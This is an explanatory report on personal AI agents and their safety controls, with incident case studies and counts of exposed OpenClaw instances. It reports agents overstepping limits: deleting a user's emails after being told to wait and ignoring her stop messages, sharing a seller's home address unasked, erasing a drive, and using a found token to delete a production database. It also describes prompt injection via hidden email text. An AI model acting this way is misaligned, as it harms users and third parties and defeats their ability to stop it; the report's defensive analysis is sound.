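# Why individual users running autonomous agents have so few safety controls

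## Personal agents, safety controls and the gap between users and firms

A personal agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks on one person's accounts or devices. It can send email, edit files, browse the web, fill in forms and pay for things, working through many steps without the person directing each one. A chatbot answers questions but takes no action. In *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, Ortutay (2026) explains the difference with email: a chatbot helps a person draft a reply, while an agent can receive the message, work out an answer and send it.

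Millions of people started using autonomous agents in 2026. Some install free software such as OpenClaw on their own computers, and others open an account with a company such as Meta or OpenAI. Firms use agents too, sometimes the same ones, but they usually have staff who decide what software may access, and they can buy products to help with this. A person at home has no such staff and mostly relies on the agent's default settings. How much this matters depends on the steps between a user's request and its effects.

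### From a message to an emptied inbox

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool here is an ordinary program with a fixed set of inputs, such as one that searches a mailbox or writes a file. For example, a person running the agent OpenClaw might send it the message "clear out my inbox" from a chat app.

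The message arrives at the gateway, which handles the software's outside communication and checks the sender against a list of permitted contacts. The runtime, the program that coordinates everything else, then assembles a long text for the model. This text contains the agent's name and reply style, notes on the user's preferences, the recent chat, the request, and descriptions of the available tools and skills. A skill is an add-on, often from a stranger, that gives the agent a new ability.

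The runtime sends the text to the model, which may run on another company's servers or on the user's own machine. The model can only produce text, so to read the mailbox it writes a request in a set format, for example to list the newest 200 messages. The runtime reads the request and runs the mail tool with a credential the user supplied during setup. A credential is a password, API key or access token that lets its holder act on an account. The mail provider receives a valid credential and returns the messages. The runtime adds them to the text and sends everything back to the model, which produces the next request, such as to archive forty messages and delete ninety others. The loop continues until the model signals that the task is complete or the runtime reaches its maximum number of steps. A report then goes back through the gateway to the chat app. Depending on the settings, the user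 may see only that report.

*Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenClaw connects the model to the file system, the command line and the web browser as well as mail, so that a sentence typed into a chat app can lead it to run a system command on the user's computer. A timer can start the same process without a message.

The inbox task can go wrong without anyone meaning harm. "Clear out" might mean archive or delete, and the model has to pick one. In *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, Li, Li and Li (2026) use the term "harmful misoperation" for cases where an agent turns an ambiguous goal into irreversible actions that the user did not intend. Axios reported in *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) that Summer Yue, who works at Meta, lost data after giving an OpenClaw agent access to email.

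The task can also go wrong because other people wrote most of what is in the inbox. Prompt injection is text, placed in material an agent reads, that makes the agent follow someone else's instructions. One of the 200 emails might contain an instruction, in white letters on a white background, to forward every password-reset message to a stranger. The model receives the user's request and the stranger's email as one text and cannot reliably distinguish commands from content. Pirch and colleagues examined four OpenClaw-type agents, including one whose developers made security the main goal, and found that all four mix trusted and untrusted text in this way. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz is concerned about both dangers and does not trust any commercial agent with email accounts or banking details.

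### The self-hosted agent, the vendor-hosted agent and the coding agent

The user of a self-hosted agent installs and configures the software and is responsible for the machine, the credentials and the settings. OpenClaw is the best-known example. Its code is free, and a non-profit foundation looks after it. The project tells its donors they are funding a public good. In economics, a public good is something people can use without paying and without leaving less for others, so each user is tempted to let others fund it. Security work on free software fits this description quite well, because a repair that one donor pays for protects every user who installs the update.

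A company runs a vendor-hosted agent as a service. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026, with a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. Muse works from a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, in Meta's cloud. OpenAI launched its equivalent, Dots, the same month. Setup takes little effort. In *Dots opens up*, the reporter Sabrina Ortiz (2026) recalls doing it by tapping a tab in the ChatGPT app. Users of vendor-hosted agents give up most of the decisions that self-hosting users have to make, including many about safety.

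Vendor-hosted agents also create an externality, a cost to people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Meta (2026) lists among Muse's benefits that it can remember friends' dietary restrictions before sending dinner invitations, but those friends may never have opened the app. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, raises this problem for the friends, family and contacts of Meta's users in general.

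A solo developer's coding agent, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, has a narrower purpose. It reads and changes the files of a software project and runs commands, typically on the developer's own laptop. Pirch and colleagues leave coding agents out of their study because the companies behind them keep tighter control over the execution environment and the tools. A coding agent can still do considerable damage to someone who works alone, because the same laptop may hold the only copy of the project and the credentials for a customer's database.

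Adoption figures exist for the first two kinds of agent, but they count different things. For OpenClaw, the usual measure is stars on GitHub, the site where its developers publish the code. A star is a bookmark that takes one click and does not require installing anything. Pirch and colleagues counted more than 360,000 stars by May 2026, which made OpenClaw the sixth most-starred project on the site. Cochran's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) calls it the fastest-growing project in GitHub's history. ClawBeat's *Hermes Went From 6K to 243K Github Stars* (2026), a machine-written summary of a blog post, puts OpenClaw at roughly 389,000 stars in September and a rival, Hermes Agent, at 243,000.

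The foundation reports a far larger number, 4.5 million "new claws" every week, but does not define a claw. That rate would add up to 234 million a year, so the figure is very likely a count of copies or sessions that the software starts, several per person, rather than of people. The number of individuals who run OpenClaw at home could be almost anywhere between the two figures.

Muse has firmer numbers. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts by 21 October, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026). However, internal data reported in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* show that just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week, out of more than 4 million who used it in some way. Those figures date from some weeks after the launch, so they do not give an exact share of the 10 million. OpenAI extended Dots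 to Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December, alongside the Pro and Business plans, according to *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. This availability limits how many people can use Dots but gives little indication of how many have switched one on. Individual use of coding agents is the hardest to estimate, because people use the same products through personal and employer accounts, and a total would not separate the two.

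### What counts as a safety control

A safety control is any measure outside the model's judgement that limits, checks, records or reverses what an agent does. Sorting controls by what they do is helpful, and the inbox can again serve as the example.

- Limiting access means giving the agent less to work with. A token that permits reading mail but not deleting it makes the worst outcome impossible, whatever the model asks for.
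- Isolating means running the agent inside a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files, programs and networks it can reach. A sandbox protects the tax records on the laptop. It does nothing for the mailbox, once the user has connected it.
- Asking first means an approval prompt: the runtime holds the deletion until the user confirms it. This works only as long as the user reads the prompts, and Meta's executives told Axios that people who must approve every small action may start approving by reflex.
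- Watching means keeping a record of what the agent does, and having someone or something look at it.
- Stopping means being able to halt a task midway or take away the agent's credentials.
- Undoing means reversing the effects. OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1*, an update to the software, added full backups, for instance. Some effects are beyond any backup, such as an email that has already reached its recipient.

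Training a model to behave well makes it less likely to issue a harmful request, while a control acts on the request after the model has issued it, whether or not the model was misled. Pirch and colleagues compare this to an operating system, which does not rely on users being careful. When a program tries to open a file, the kernel, the core of the system, checks whether the program has permission and refuses if it does not. They argue that an agent's runtime should likewise treat the model as untrusted. In many OpenClaw-type agents, however, the model, tools, memory and file access share a single level of trust.

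Written instructions are not controls by the definition above, though users can easily mistake them for controls. OpenClaw-style agents keep text files that describe the agent's personality and preferences, and these usually include security guidance for the model. A user can add a line such as "never delete anything without asking me", but the runtime only passes that line to the model along with everything else, and later text can override it.

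Training the model still matters because permissions can allow or forbid deletion in general, but they don't separate a newsletter from a letter about a mortgage. Once the user has granted the right to delete, the model decides which of them to delete. Some vendors try to limit this discretion with a second AI. Muse has a separate agent called Sentinel on the same virtual machine, which must approve each action that would reach the internet. Sentinel counts as a control because its approval doesn't depend on Muse's own judgement. If it relies on a similar model, though, the same deceptive email might fool both.

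### Control by control

A firm that pays for ChatGPT Business or Enterprise gets an administrator's console as well as agents. OpenAI says administrators can use the console to set defaults for the whole organisation, review who has connected what, and disable an app's access. Since 22 May they can also view the activity and usage of "workspace agents", the shared agents that teams build (OpenAI, 2026). From 8 June they can choose when ChatGPT must ask an employee before it uses a connected app, according to OpenAI's release notes (2026). OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) is addressed to a customer's security, legal, compliance and IT staff, which a solo user does not have.

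| Control | Solo user, self-hosted (OpenClaw) | Solo user, vendor-hosted (mainly Muse) | Firm with a security team (ChatGPT Enterprise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit access | The agent can use the accounts and keys the user connects; permission controls are partial | The user picks the apps and can allow reading mail without sending it | Administrators set rules for the organisation and for single apps |
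| Isolate | Partial sandboxing, which may need configuration | Separate virtual machine, with Sentinel between Muse and the internet | Agents can run in the cloud, using tools the firm has approved |
| Ask first | Depends on the user's configuration; a written instruction binds nothing | Muse asks before sensitive actions such as emails and purchases | Administrators decide when employees must get a prompt |
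| Watch | The user, reading what the chat app displays | The user, reading a full audit trail | Administrators, viewing activity across the firm |
| Stop | The user shuts the program down | The user disconnects a service or, in Dots, stops or redirects the task | Administrators disable an app's access |
| Undo | Backups, if the user makes them | Return guarantee on eligible purchases | Whatever backups the firm's own staff keep |

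The entries for OpenClaw's sandboxing and permissions follow the ratings of Pirch and colleagues, who mark a protection as partial if it covers only some entry points or needs extra configuration. They also found that OpenClaw has no system logging and no network filtering (a list of approved addresses to which it may send data). The entries for Muse come from Meta's own description of the product, which explains how the controls should work but not how well they withstand attacks. A firm may have a console that nobody checks.

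Even so, the contrast between the two solo users is about as large as the contrast between a solo user and a firm. A person on Muse has some version of every control without having to configure a sandbox, but has nobody else to watch the agent. OpenAI's Computer History, a feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's recent activity across apps and websites, shows the difference. It is off by default for everyone. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Computer History in ChatGPT for macOS* that a firm's administrator has to grant access before an employee can choose to switch it on. A Pro subscriber can switch it on without anyone's permission. Codex works similarly for developers. A browser mode that exposes network traffic and other technical detail is off until the user enables it, and OpenAI notes that a firm's administrators can block it for everyone in the firm. In both cases the individual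 and the firm have the same software with the same cautious default, but the firm also has an administrator who can refuse access.

### Missing controls or unused controls

The claim that individuals have few safety controls can therefore mean that the controls are unavailable to them, because nobody has built them or because the companies that build them sell only to firms. It can also mean that the controls are available, often for free, but people do not use them.

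Some evidence supports the idea that controls are missing. None of the four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined keeps text from different tools separate, so a self-hosting user could not get that protection from any of them, however careful or willing to pay. Microsoft has built Scout on OpenClaw's technology and advertises enterprise-grade security and controls for it, which suggests that at least some of the work on security controls goes to firms first.

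Some evidence also suggests that available controls go unused. NemoClaw, one of the same four agents, is a wrapper from the chip company Nvidia that runs all of OpenClaw inside a sandbox and filters its network traffic. It is open source, and OpenClaw's foundation says a single command installs it. A hobbyist who runs OpenClaw without it forgoes two of the protections that the plain version offers only partly or not at all. That may be a mistake, or a sensible decision by someone who tried the sandbox and found that half the useful features stopped working. Pirch and colleagues conclude that running these agents securely takes detailed knowledge of the system and careful configuration, and controls that demand this much are less accessible to most people than to experts.

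The remedy depends on whether a control is missing or is available but switched off. If it is missing, somebody has to build it and find the money to maintain it. If it is available but stays off, a better default or an easier setup would probably do more than another product. Which case applies may well vary from one control to the next, and finding out takes evidence about users as well as software, such as how many people with a self-hosted agent know that a sandbox is available and what they lose when they turn it on.

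## How personal agents delete data and exceed their instructions

An accident is harm that an agent causes when nobody is attacking it. Accidents help show whether users lacked controls or just didn't use them, because a control can prevent an accident even if it couldn't stop a determined attacker. If a simple limit would have prevented the damage, the remaining question is whether that limit was available to the user.

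### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on making AI systems do what people intend. For some weeks she had OpenClaw sort a small test inbox, and it worked well. In February 2026 she connected it to her real inbox and told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete" but "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails without waiting for her approval, according to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces.

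Yue attributes this to the agent losing the instruction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window, and each email the agent reads uses some of that space. For example, a window of 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words) would hold about 400 emails of 500 tokens each. When the window is nearly full, OpenClaw replaces the older part of the conversation with a short summary, a process called compaction. If the summary leaves out an instruction given at the start of the task, the model receives a description of an inbox clean-up in progress, but nothing showing that the user wanted to approve anything.

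The test inbox was probably too small to trigger compaction, in which case more testing on it would not have revealed the problem. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, other users had complained on GitHub of losing days of context when OpenClaw compacted a conversation without telling them.

Yue was not certain that compaction was the only cause. Someone on X suggested that OpenClaw's standing instructions had told the agent to be proactive. She replied that she had already deleted every such line she could find, but might have missed one. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes this exchange and her admission that she had made a "rookie mistake."

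Her screenshot also shows her trying to stop the agent from her phone. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one labelled a "nuclear option" to trash everything in the inbox older than 15 February except messages on a list to keep. Yue ran to the Mac mini hosting OpenClaw and killed all of its processes by hand.

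The release notes for OpenClaw version 2026.2.24 (OpenClaw, 2026), dated the day after Yue's post, suggest why her messages failed. OpenClaw halts the agent when an incoming chat message matches a phrase on its stop list. The new version added "stop openclaw" to the list, made it work with exclamation marks, and made an exact "do not do that" a stop command too. The notes don't mention Yue, but these phrases are almost identical to two of her three messages. Before the change, those messages most likely reached the model as ordinary chat, if they reached it at all while it was busy. The stop phrase still has to be the whole message, and the notes don't list "Stop don't do anything", so a panicking user could still type something that OpenClaw doesn't recognize as a stop command.

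Reports of the damage vary. TechBriefly (2026) puts it at more than 200 deleted emails. A speaker quoted by Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, said the agent had deleted Yue's entire inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) states only that it "attempted to delete" emails. Yue's first post describes the agent "deleting your inbox" and gives no number. A second screenshot, which The Daily Star transcribes, contains the agent's own report that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails". So the agent did act on hundreds of emails, archiving some and moving others to the trash. Nothing in the posts supports the figure of 200 or the loss of the entire inbox. Even "hundreds" comes from text that the model generated, and nobody has published a count from the mailbox itself.

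Archiving a message only removes it from the inbox view. The commands in the screenshot were for Gmail, which normally keeps trashed mail for 30 days, so Yue could probably recover most or all of the messages, though she would have to sort through hundreds of them. Axios stated that she lost data, which is more than she said in her posts. As far as anyone has reported, the incident harmed only her.

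### Messages and a sale in the user's name

Chris Boyd, a software engineer, started experimenting with OpenClaw in late January 2026 by having it send him a news digest every morning. He then gave it access to iMessage, and it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and spammed other contacts, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026). The digest had carried little risk because a mistake would have reached only Boyd. Access to iMessage let the agent reach everyone he knew, and nothing limited how many messages it could send or to whom. The messages couldn't be taken back once people had seen them, and most of the annoyance fell on people who had not chosen to use an agent.

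Matt Robb's case is less dramatic but in some ways more worrying, because the agent did roughly what it is advertised to do. TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* reports that Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto, decided in September 2026 to let Muse manage his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day. When a buyer named Usman asked whether a keyboard was still available, Muse answered in Robb's name, agreed on a price and sent Robb's address.

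Several hours later, Usman arrived at the building with his wife and daughter and messaged to say so. The reply was "yep I'm here!", but Robb was out and knew nothing about the sale. Usman gave up after 20 minutes, and an hour later he received an apology saying Robb had "got tied up". Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) takes this account from a Guardian investigation, which interviewed both men. The case is better documented than most because the Guardian also reviewed messages from the exchange.

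What Robb had authorised is less clear. He told the Guardian that he had entered his address as the pickup location but never permitted Muse to give it to buyers. He also said Muse had accepted low offers without asking him. Meta says Muse usually asks for permission, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reconciles the two accounts by reporting that Robb had allowed Marketplace replies through a standing setting and expected Muse to ask again before arranging a visit. Muse treated that one permission as covering the price, the address and the meeting.

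The setting may well have worked as Meta designed it. But a person who lets an assistant answer questions about a keyboard has not obviously agreed to let it invite strangers to their home, and a single switch for "replies" doesn't let users allow one without the other. Robb can't undo the disclosure of his address to Usman. Usman's family wasted an evening, and he believed throughout the exchange that he was talking to Robb.

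### Coding agents and erased drives

Tassos M, a photographer and graphic designer, was building a small program for rating and sorting photos. He was using Antigravity, a coding agent that Google advertises to hobbyists as well as professional developers. In late November 2025 he asked it to clear the project's cache, a folder of temporary files. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433*, the agent ran `rmdir /s /q d:\`. This Windows command deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation, and the agent had applied it to the whole D: drive instead of the cache folder.

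The command also bypasses the recycle bin. According to TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized*, Antigravity was in Turbo mode, which lets the agent run commands without waiting for the user. Recovery software largely failed. Tassos still lost little because he had copies of most of the files on another drive, according to Slashdot's *Google's Vibe Coding Platform Deletes Entire Drive* (2025). Google said it was investigating.

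Someone without a second copy can lose much more. In *Antigravity Delete My C: Drive*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user describes two such deletions. The first erased many projects and the seed phrases (lists of words that unlock a cryptocurrency wallet) for 0.4 bitcoin and 3,200 XRP. A recovery program returned about 500,000 unnamed files in 300 folders, and the user gave up. Nobody appears to have checked this account, so it is much weaker evidence than Tassos's, which came with a video of the agent's console.

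The best-documented deletion happened at PocketOS, a small company founded by Jer Crane that makes software car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, Crane's coding tool, Cursor, was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system kept for testing. Crane describes what happened next in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

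The agent found that a credential didn't match and decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. It had no credential for that, so it searched the files on the machine and found a token in one unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, without knowing that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single request to Railway's API, which lets programs send commands to the host. Nine seconds later, the live database and the backups that Railway stored on the same volume were gone.

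The most recent copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who came to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The firms lost a weekend of normal business because of an agent they had never used. Railway later recovered the data, and Crane posted the news on 27 April, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

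Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane says that every Railway token is in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed and that Crane's had access to the whole account, but admits that the setup process made the broadest choice the easiest. Both could be right, because the narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists mostly restrict where a token works, such as one project or environment, while Crane wanted tokens that restrict what the holder can do. A token limited to the live environment would still have been a problem if it could both change a domain and delete a database there.

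### Why an instruction is not a limit

Yue and Crane both had rules in place, but the rules failed for different reasons. Yue's rule probably disappeared from the text the model received. Crane's rules seem to have been present, but their wording did not quite cover what the agent did. The agent afterwards quoted one that forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is a program that tracks changes to code, whereas the agent had deleted a database by sending a web request to a hosting company. A person would see at once that the rule's purpose covered this too, but the model did not make that connection when it chose the action.

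Both rules were also written instructions, which the runtime passes to the model but does not enforce. Crane describes system prompts as "advisory, not enforcing."

An enforced limit, such as a read-only credential for the mailbox, holds even if compaction removes the user's instruction, the model misreads it, or the user never gives one.

The difference grows with the length of the task. Suppose a model follows an instruction 99.9% of the time, and a long job gives it 1,000 chances to break that instruction. If each chance is independent, the probability of at least one violation is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Real violations are not independent. In Yue's case they clustered because nothing prevented further deletions once the instruction was gone. Better models will break instructions less often at each chance, but people also give them longer jobs, so the total risk may not fall at the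 same rate.

Both agents also produced what press reports treated as confessions. Asked whether it remembered the rule, Yue's agent replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Her question had just restated the rule, so the model could have produced this reply even if, as she theorized, it had lost the original instruction. PocketOS's agent listed the principles it had violated. These texts are poor evidence of what caused the deletions, because a model asked to explain an error generates a plausible explanation from the conversation. They do show that a model can state a rule correctly soon after acting against it.

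Yue's agent also said it had saved her requirement to its memory as a hard rule. This might help a little, since a rule in a saved file is more likely to survive compaction than a chat message, but it is still only an instruction.

Enforced limits can fail too. Cursor's Plan Mode is meant to restrict the agent to reading files until the user approves a plan. According to Crane, a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in it in December 2025, after an agent deleted files despite an order to halt. A limit can also cover less than its owner believes, as with Crane's token and Robb's setting. But unlike an instruction, a limit can be reliably checked in advance by trying the forbidden action and seeing whether the system blocks it. Testing an instruction shows only that the model followed it that time.

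### Which control would have been enough

In each case a single control would probably have prevented most of the harm.

| Case | Control that would have been enough | Who could have supplied it | Could anyone undo the damage? | Who bore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue (OpenClaw) | Permission to read mail but not change it | Yue | Probably most of it, from the trash and archive | Yue |
| Boyd (OpenClaw) | A list of people the agent may message | OpenClaw's developers, or Boyd by not connecting iMessage | No | Boyd, his wife and his contacts |
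| Robb (Muse) | An approval prompt before the agent shares an address | Meta | No | Robb, and Usman's family |
| Tassos (Antigravity) | A sandbox limited to the project folder | Google, or Tassos with some technical work | Mostly, from his own second copy | Tassos |
| Crane (Cursor, Railway) | A delay before deletion takes effect | Railway | The data, after about three days | PocketOS and the rental firms |

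Yue's case is the clearest. She had asked only for suggestions, which the agent could have made without permission to alter the mailbox. After approving the list, she would have had to delete the messages herself or supply a second credential, but that would have been less trouble than rushing to a Mac mini to stop the agent.

A sandbox would have protected Tassos more reliably than an approval prompt, which he could have had by leaving Turbo mode off. The prompt would have shown him a line of Windows code in which the destructive part was the two characters after the drive letter. A professional developer might have caught that, but Tassos is a photographer who uses an agent because he doesn't write code, and he might well have clicked yes.

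A prompt suits Robb's case better, because anyone can answer "Send your home address to Usman?" Prompts would have to be limited to addresses, meetings and prices, since approving every reply would leave Robb doing the work himself. Even a notification would have helped, because several hours passed between the agreement and Usman's arrival. Robb could have cancelled the visit, though Usman would already have had his address.

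Several controls could have protected Crane's data, including a narrower token, an independent backup and a delay before deletion. The delay is the strongest because it works whatever token the agent finds. Railway already gave anyone who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. A small customer could not have bought or configured a delay for the API in April. Within days of the accident, Railway extended the delay to the API for every customer by default.

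The five cases don't all have the same explanation. Yue could have limited her agent's access, and Tassos could at least have kept the prompts. Robb and Crane depended on a company to build the right control into its service. Boyd falls in between, because he could have denied his agent access to iMessage, but only by giving up the feature he was trying out.

Protection is also harder than it looks in hindsight. Each accident called for a different control, and none of the five people knew beforehand which accident they would have. To be safe from all five, a solo user would need restricted credentials, a list of recipients, well-chosen prompts, a sandbox and a host that delays deletion. A separate backup comes closest to a general precaution. It would have limited the damage in all three deletion cases, but it would not have helped with Boyd's messages or Robb's address.

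### What incident reports leave uncounted

Everyone behind these accounts chose to publish them, and most had an audience or a grievance. Yue's post drew close to 10 million views, according to Ahmed, largely because of her job. Robb reviews technology for a living. Crane wrote to warn other customers about two suppliers, invited reporters to get in touch and had already contacted a lawyer. This makes the accounts a poor sample, though they may still be accurate, and Railway confirmed the core of Crane's. Other users may never notice that an agent archived a few important emails, or may be too embarrassed to say so.

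Retelling can also make a few incidents look like many, because new reports repeat earlier ones. Windows Central's article on Yue recalls a 2025 case in which Replit's coding agent wiped a company's work, and The Daily Star's article on Yue also mentions Boyd. Details change in the retelling too. The Daily Star reported that all 500 of Boyd's messages went to random contacts, while Bloomberg's original report said they went to Boyd and his wife, and that other contacts also received spam.

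Incident databases inherit these problems. The AI Incident Database's editors created their entry on Yue from one news article, almost four months after the event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects incidents from the news. The AI-written summary in its entry, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, says the agent deleted hundreds of emails but leaves out the archiving. Totals from such databases depend on press interest as well as the number of accidents, so the count could fall if journalists stop covering deleted inboxes, even while the accidents continue.

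Calculating a rate would also require a denominator, such as the number of tasks that agents complete without trouble. Muse has millions of weekly users, and Robb's sale is a single case, but dividing one by the other would be meaningless without knowing what share of accidents becomes public. The companies that run vendor-hosted agents are in the best position to measure the rate, because the tasks run on their servers and users can report problems in the app. For self-hosted agents, no single organisation sees all the tasks.

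Individual users face the same problem on a smaller scale when they decide whether to trust an agent. A statistical rule of thumb is that after n trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. If Yue had run her agent on the test inbox 30 times without a problem, its failure rate could still plausibly have been as high as about 10% per run. That calculation also assumes that the next run resembles the earlier ones, but her real inbox differed in size, which triggered compaction.

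The cases also can't show whether solo users have more accidents than firms. A company whose agent deletes a database has good reasons to keep quiet, and its staff may restore the data before outsiders hear of it.

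## How personal agents leak credentials, and who else is harmed

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a token it had found in an unrelated file. A thief who found it could have done the same damage without an agent, because most online services accept a valid token from whoever presents it. A token usually also bypasses the login code on the owner's phone, because the owner passed that check before the service issued the token. A stranger with a leaked credential can therefore use the account until someone notices and cancels the credential.

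### Why agents collect credentials in one place

An agent needs a credential for almost every account it uses, so it becomes more useful as its owner gives it more of them. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenClaw connects to more than twenty messaging services and often keeps keys in unencrypted files. This overview relies partly on press coverage, but *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), from the security vendor Hunt.io, gives a similar account of key storage. It describes control interfaces that hold credentials for several AI services at once.

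Skills add to the credentials an agent collects. Cyera, which sells data-security software, reports in *The OpenClaw Security Saga* that it found more than 127 skills that request private keys or passwords. Some request the secret key to a Stripe payment account, and others request the keys to a cryptocurrency wallet or the master password to a password manager. Requesting a key isn't necessarily malicious, since a skill that issues refunds needs access to the payment account. A master password is a greater risk because it unlocks everything the person has stored in the password manager.

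Without an agent, these credentials would be spread across a phone, a browser and a few apps, and a thief would have to break into each one. The agent puts them within reach of a single program that also reads messages from strangers. With a vendor-hosted agent such as Muse, the company stores the connections, so the user has no file to leave unprotected, but a single breach at the company could expose many people at once.

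Personal agents leak credentials in four main ways: through an exposed instance, a malicious skill, prompt injection, or a breach at a service the agent connects to.

### Exposed instances

A self-hosted agent has a control interface, a web page where the owner talks to the agent and changes its settings. An instance is exposed if anyone on the public internet can reach this page. According to Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, OpenClaw by default accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, and its documentation recommends an encrypted tunnel for connecting from elsewhere. So in most cases of exposure, somebody changed the safe default, perhaps to reach the agent from a phone or because they were setting it up on a rented server.

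Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, a penetration tester (someone companies pay to break into their systems), found hundreds of exposed servers in a quick search. O'Reilly said that if the interface was also misconfigured, an outsider could read the agent's whole configuration file, including every credential in it, along with months of private messages and attachments. The outsider could also write to the owner's contacts in the owner's name and filter what the owner saw. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit research organisation, dates a very similar discovery, probably the same one, to 25 January 2026.

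Several organisations then tried to count exposed instances across the internet, and most of them sell security products. Censys scans the internet and sells tools for finding exposed systems. SecurityScorecard, which published *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, rates the security of companies. Cyera's *Claw Chain* (2026) gives two figures from Shodan and ZoomEye, which are search engines for internet-connected devices, on a page that also promotes Cyera's platform. The security blog CyberDesserts ran its own search of Censys data for *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026). The latest count is again from Censys, and Sabin (2026) reported it in October in *Companies are building with AI*.

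| Date (2026) | Who counted | Method | Exposed instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | Titles of web pages | 21,639 |
| February | SecurityScorecard | Its own scan, over the first 24 hours | More than 40,000 |
| 31 March | CyberDesserts | Censys data, limited to machines that had just answered a scan | 63,070 |
| May | Cyera | Search on Shodan | About 65,000 |
| May | Cyera | Search on ZoomEye | About 180,000 |
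| July | Censys, via Sabin | Control panels facing the internet | More than 54,000 |

Some of the apparent doubling between January and February was probably real growth. SecurityScorecard's count kept rising after the first day, which the company attributes to more people adopting OpenClaw. Censys's search terms may also explain some of the increase, because it searched for page titles containing the project's two earlier names and could have missed instances that already used the new one. SecurityScorecard's 40,214 instances correspond to only 28,663 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, so the number of instances is not the number of machines.

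The two May figures can't simply be added, because Shodan and ZoomEye search the same internet and a server that appears in both would be counted twice. If ZoomEye's results include all of Shodan's, the total is 180,000. If they have no servers in common, it is 245,000. No published comparison shows how much they overlap. Cyera lists the figures side by side, while ThaiCERT, Thailand's national cybersecurity response team, treats them as the ends of a range in *Claw Chain Vulnerabilities in OpenClaw Could Lead to Data Theft*. A range is better than a sum, but it still assumes that both engines define an instance the same way.

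Searches of a single database can disagree even more. Etay Maor of the security vendor Cato Networks searched Censys for OpenClaw during an interview at the RSAC security conference in March and got almost 500,000 results, according to Claw Times's summary of a VentureBeat article. CyberDesserts searched the same database on 31 March and got about an eighth as many. Its search included only machines that Censys had identified as running OpenClaw and that had responded since the previous day. A looser search would probably also include servers that had already gone offline and pages that only mention the name.

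For the same reason, it's hard to say whether exposure is falling. CyberDesserts reports a drop of roughly 53% in six weeks, but it compares its own March count with SecurityScorecard's February count of 135,000. The three figures based on Censys data are somewhat more comparable, although the search terms changed each time. They suggest a rise from January to March and then a small decline by July.

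None of these figures measures leaks. Most of the instances Censys found in January required a token before visitors could see anything. Censys warned in a later report that exposure alone doesn't prove a system is vulnerable or compromised, as Hinton (2026) notes in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw*. SecurityScorecard's estimates of vulnerability are also hard to interpret. Its own page says 35.4% of deployments are vulnerable, while an Infosecurity Magazine article gives 63% but links only 1,493 instances to known vulnerabilities. SecurityScorecard also matched 549 instances with earlier breaches, but a breach at the same address could have happened before anyone installed OpenClaw there.

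The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Exposes Widespread Security Vulnerabilities and Data Leaks* (2026) reports that more than 1,800 exposed instances leaked keys, credentials and other sensitive data. The claim comes from an AI-written summary of news coverage, and the summary doesn't explain how anyone established it.

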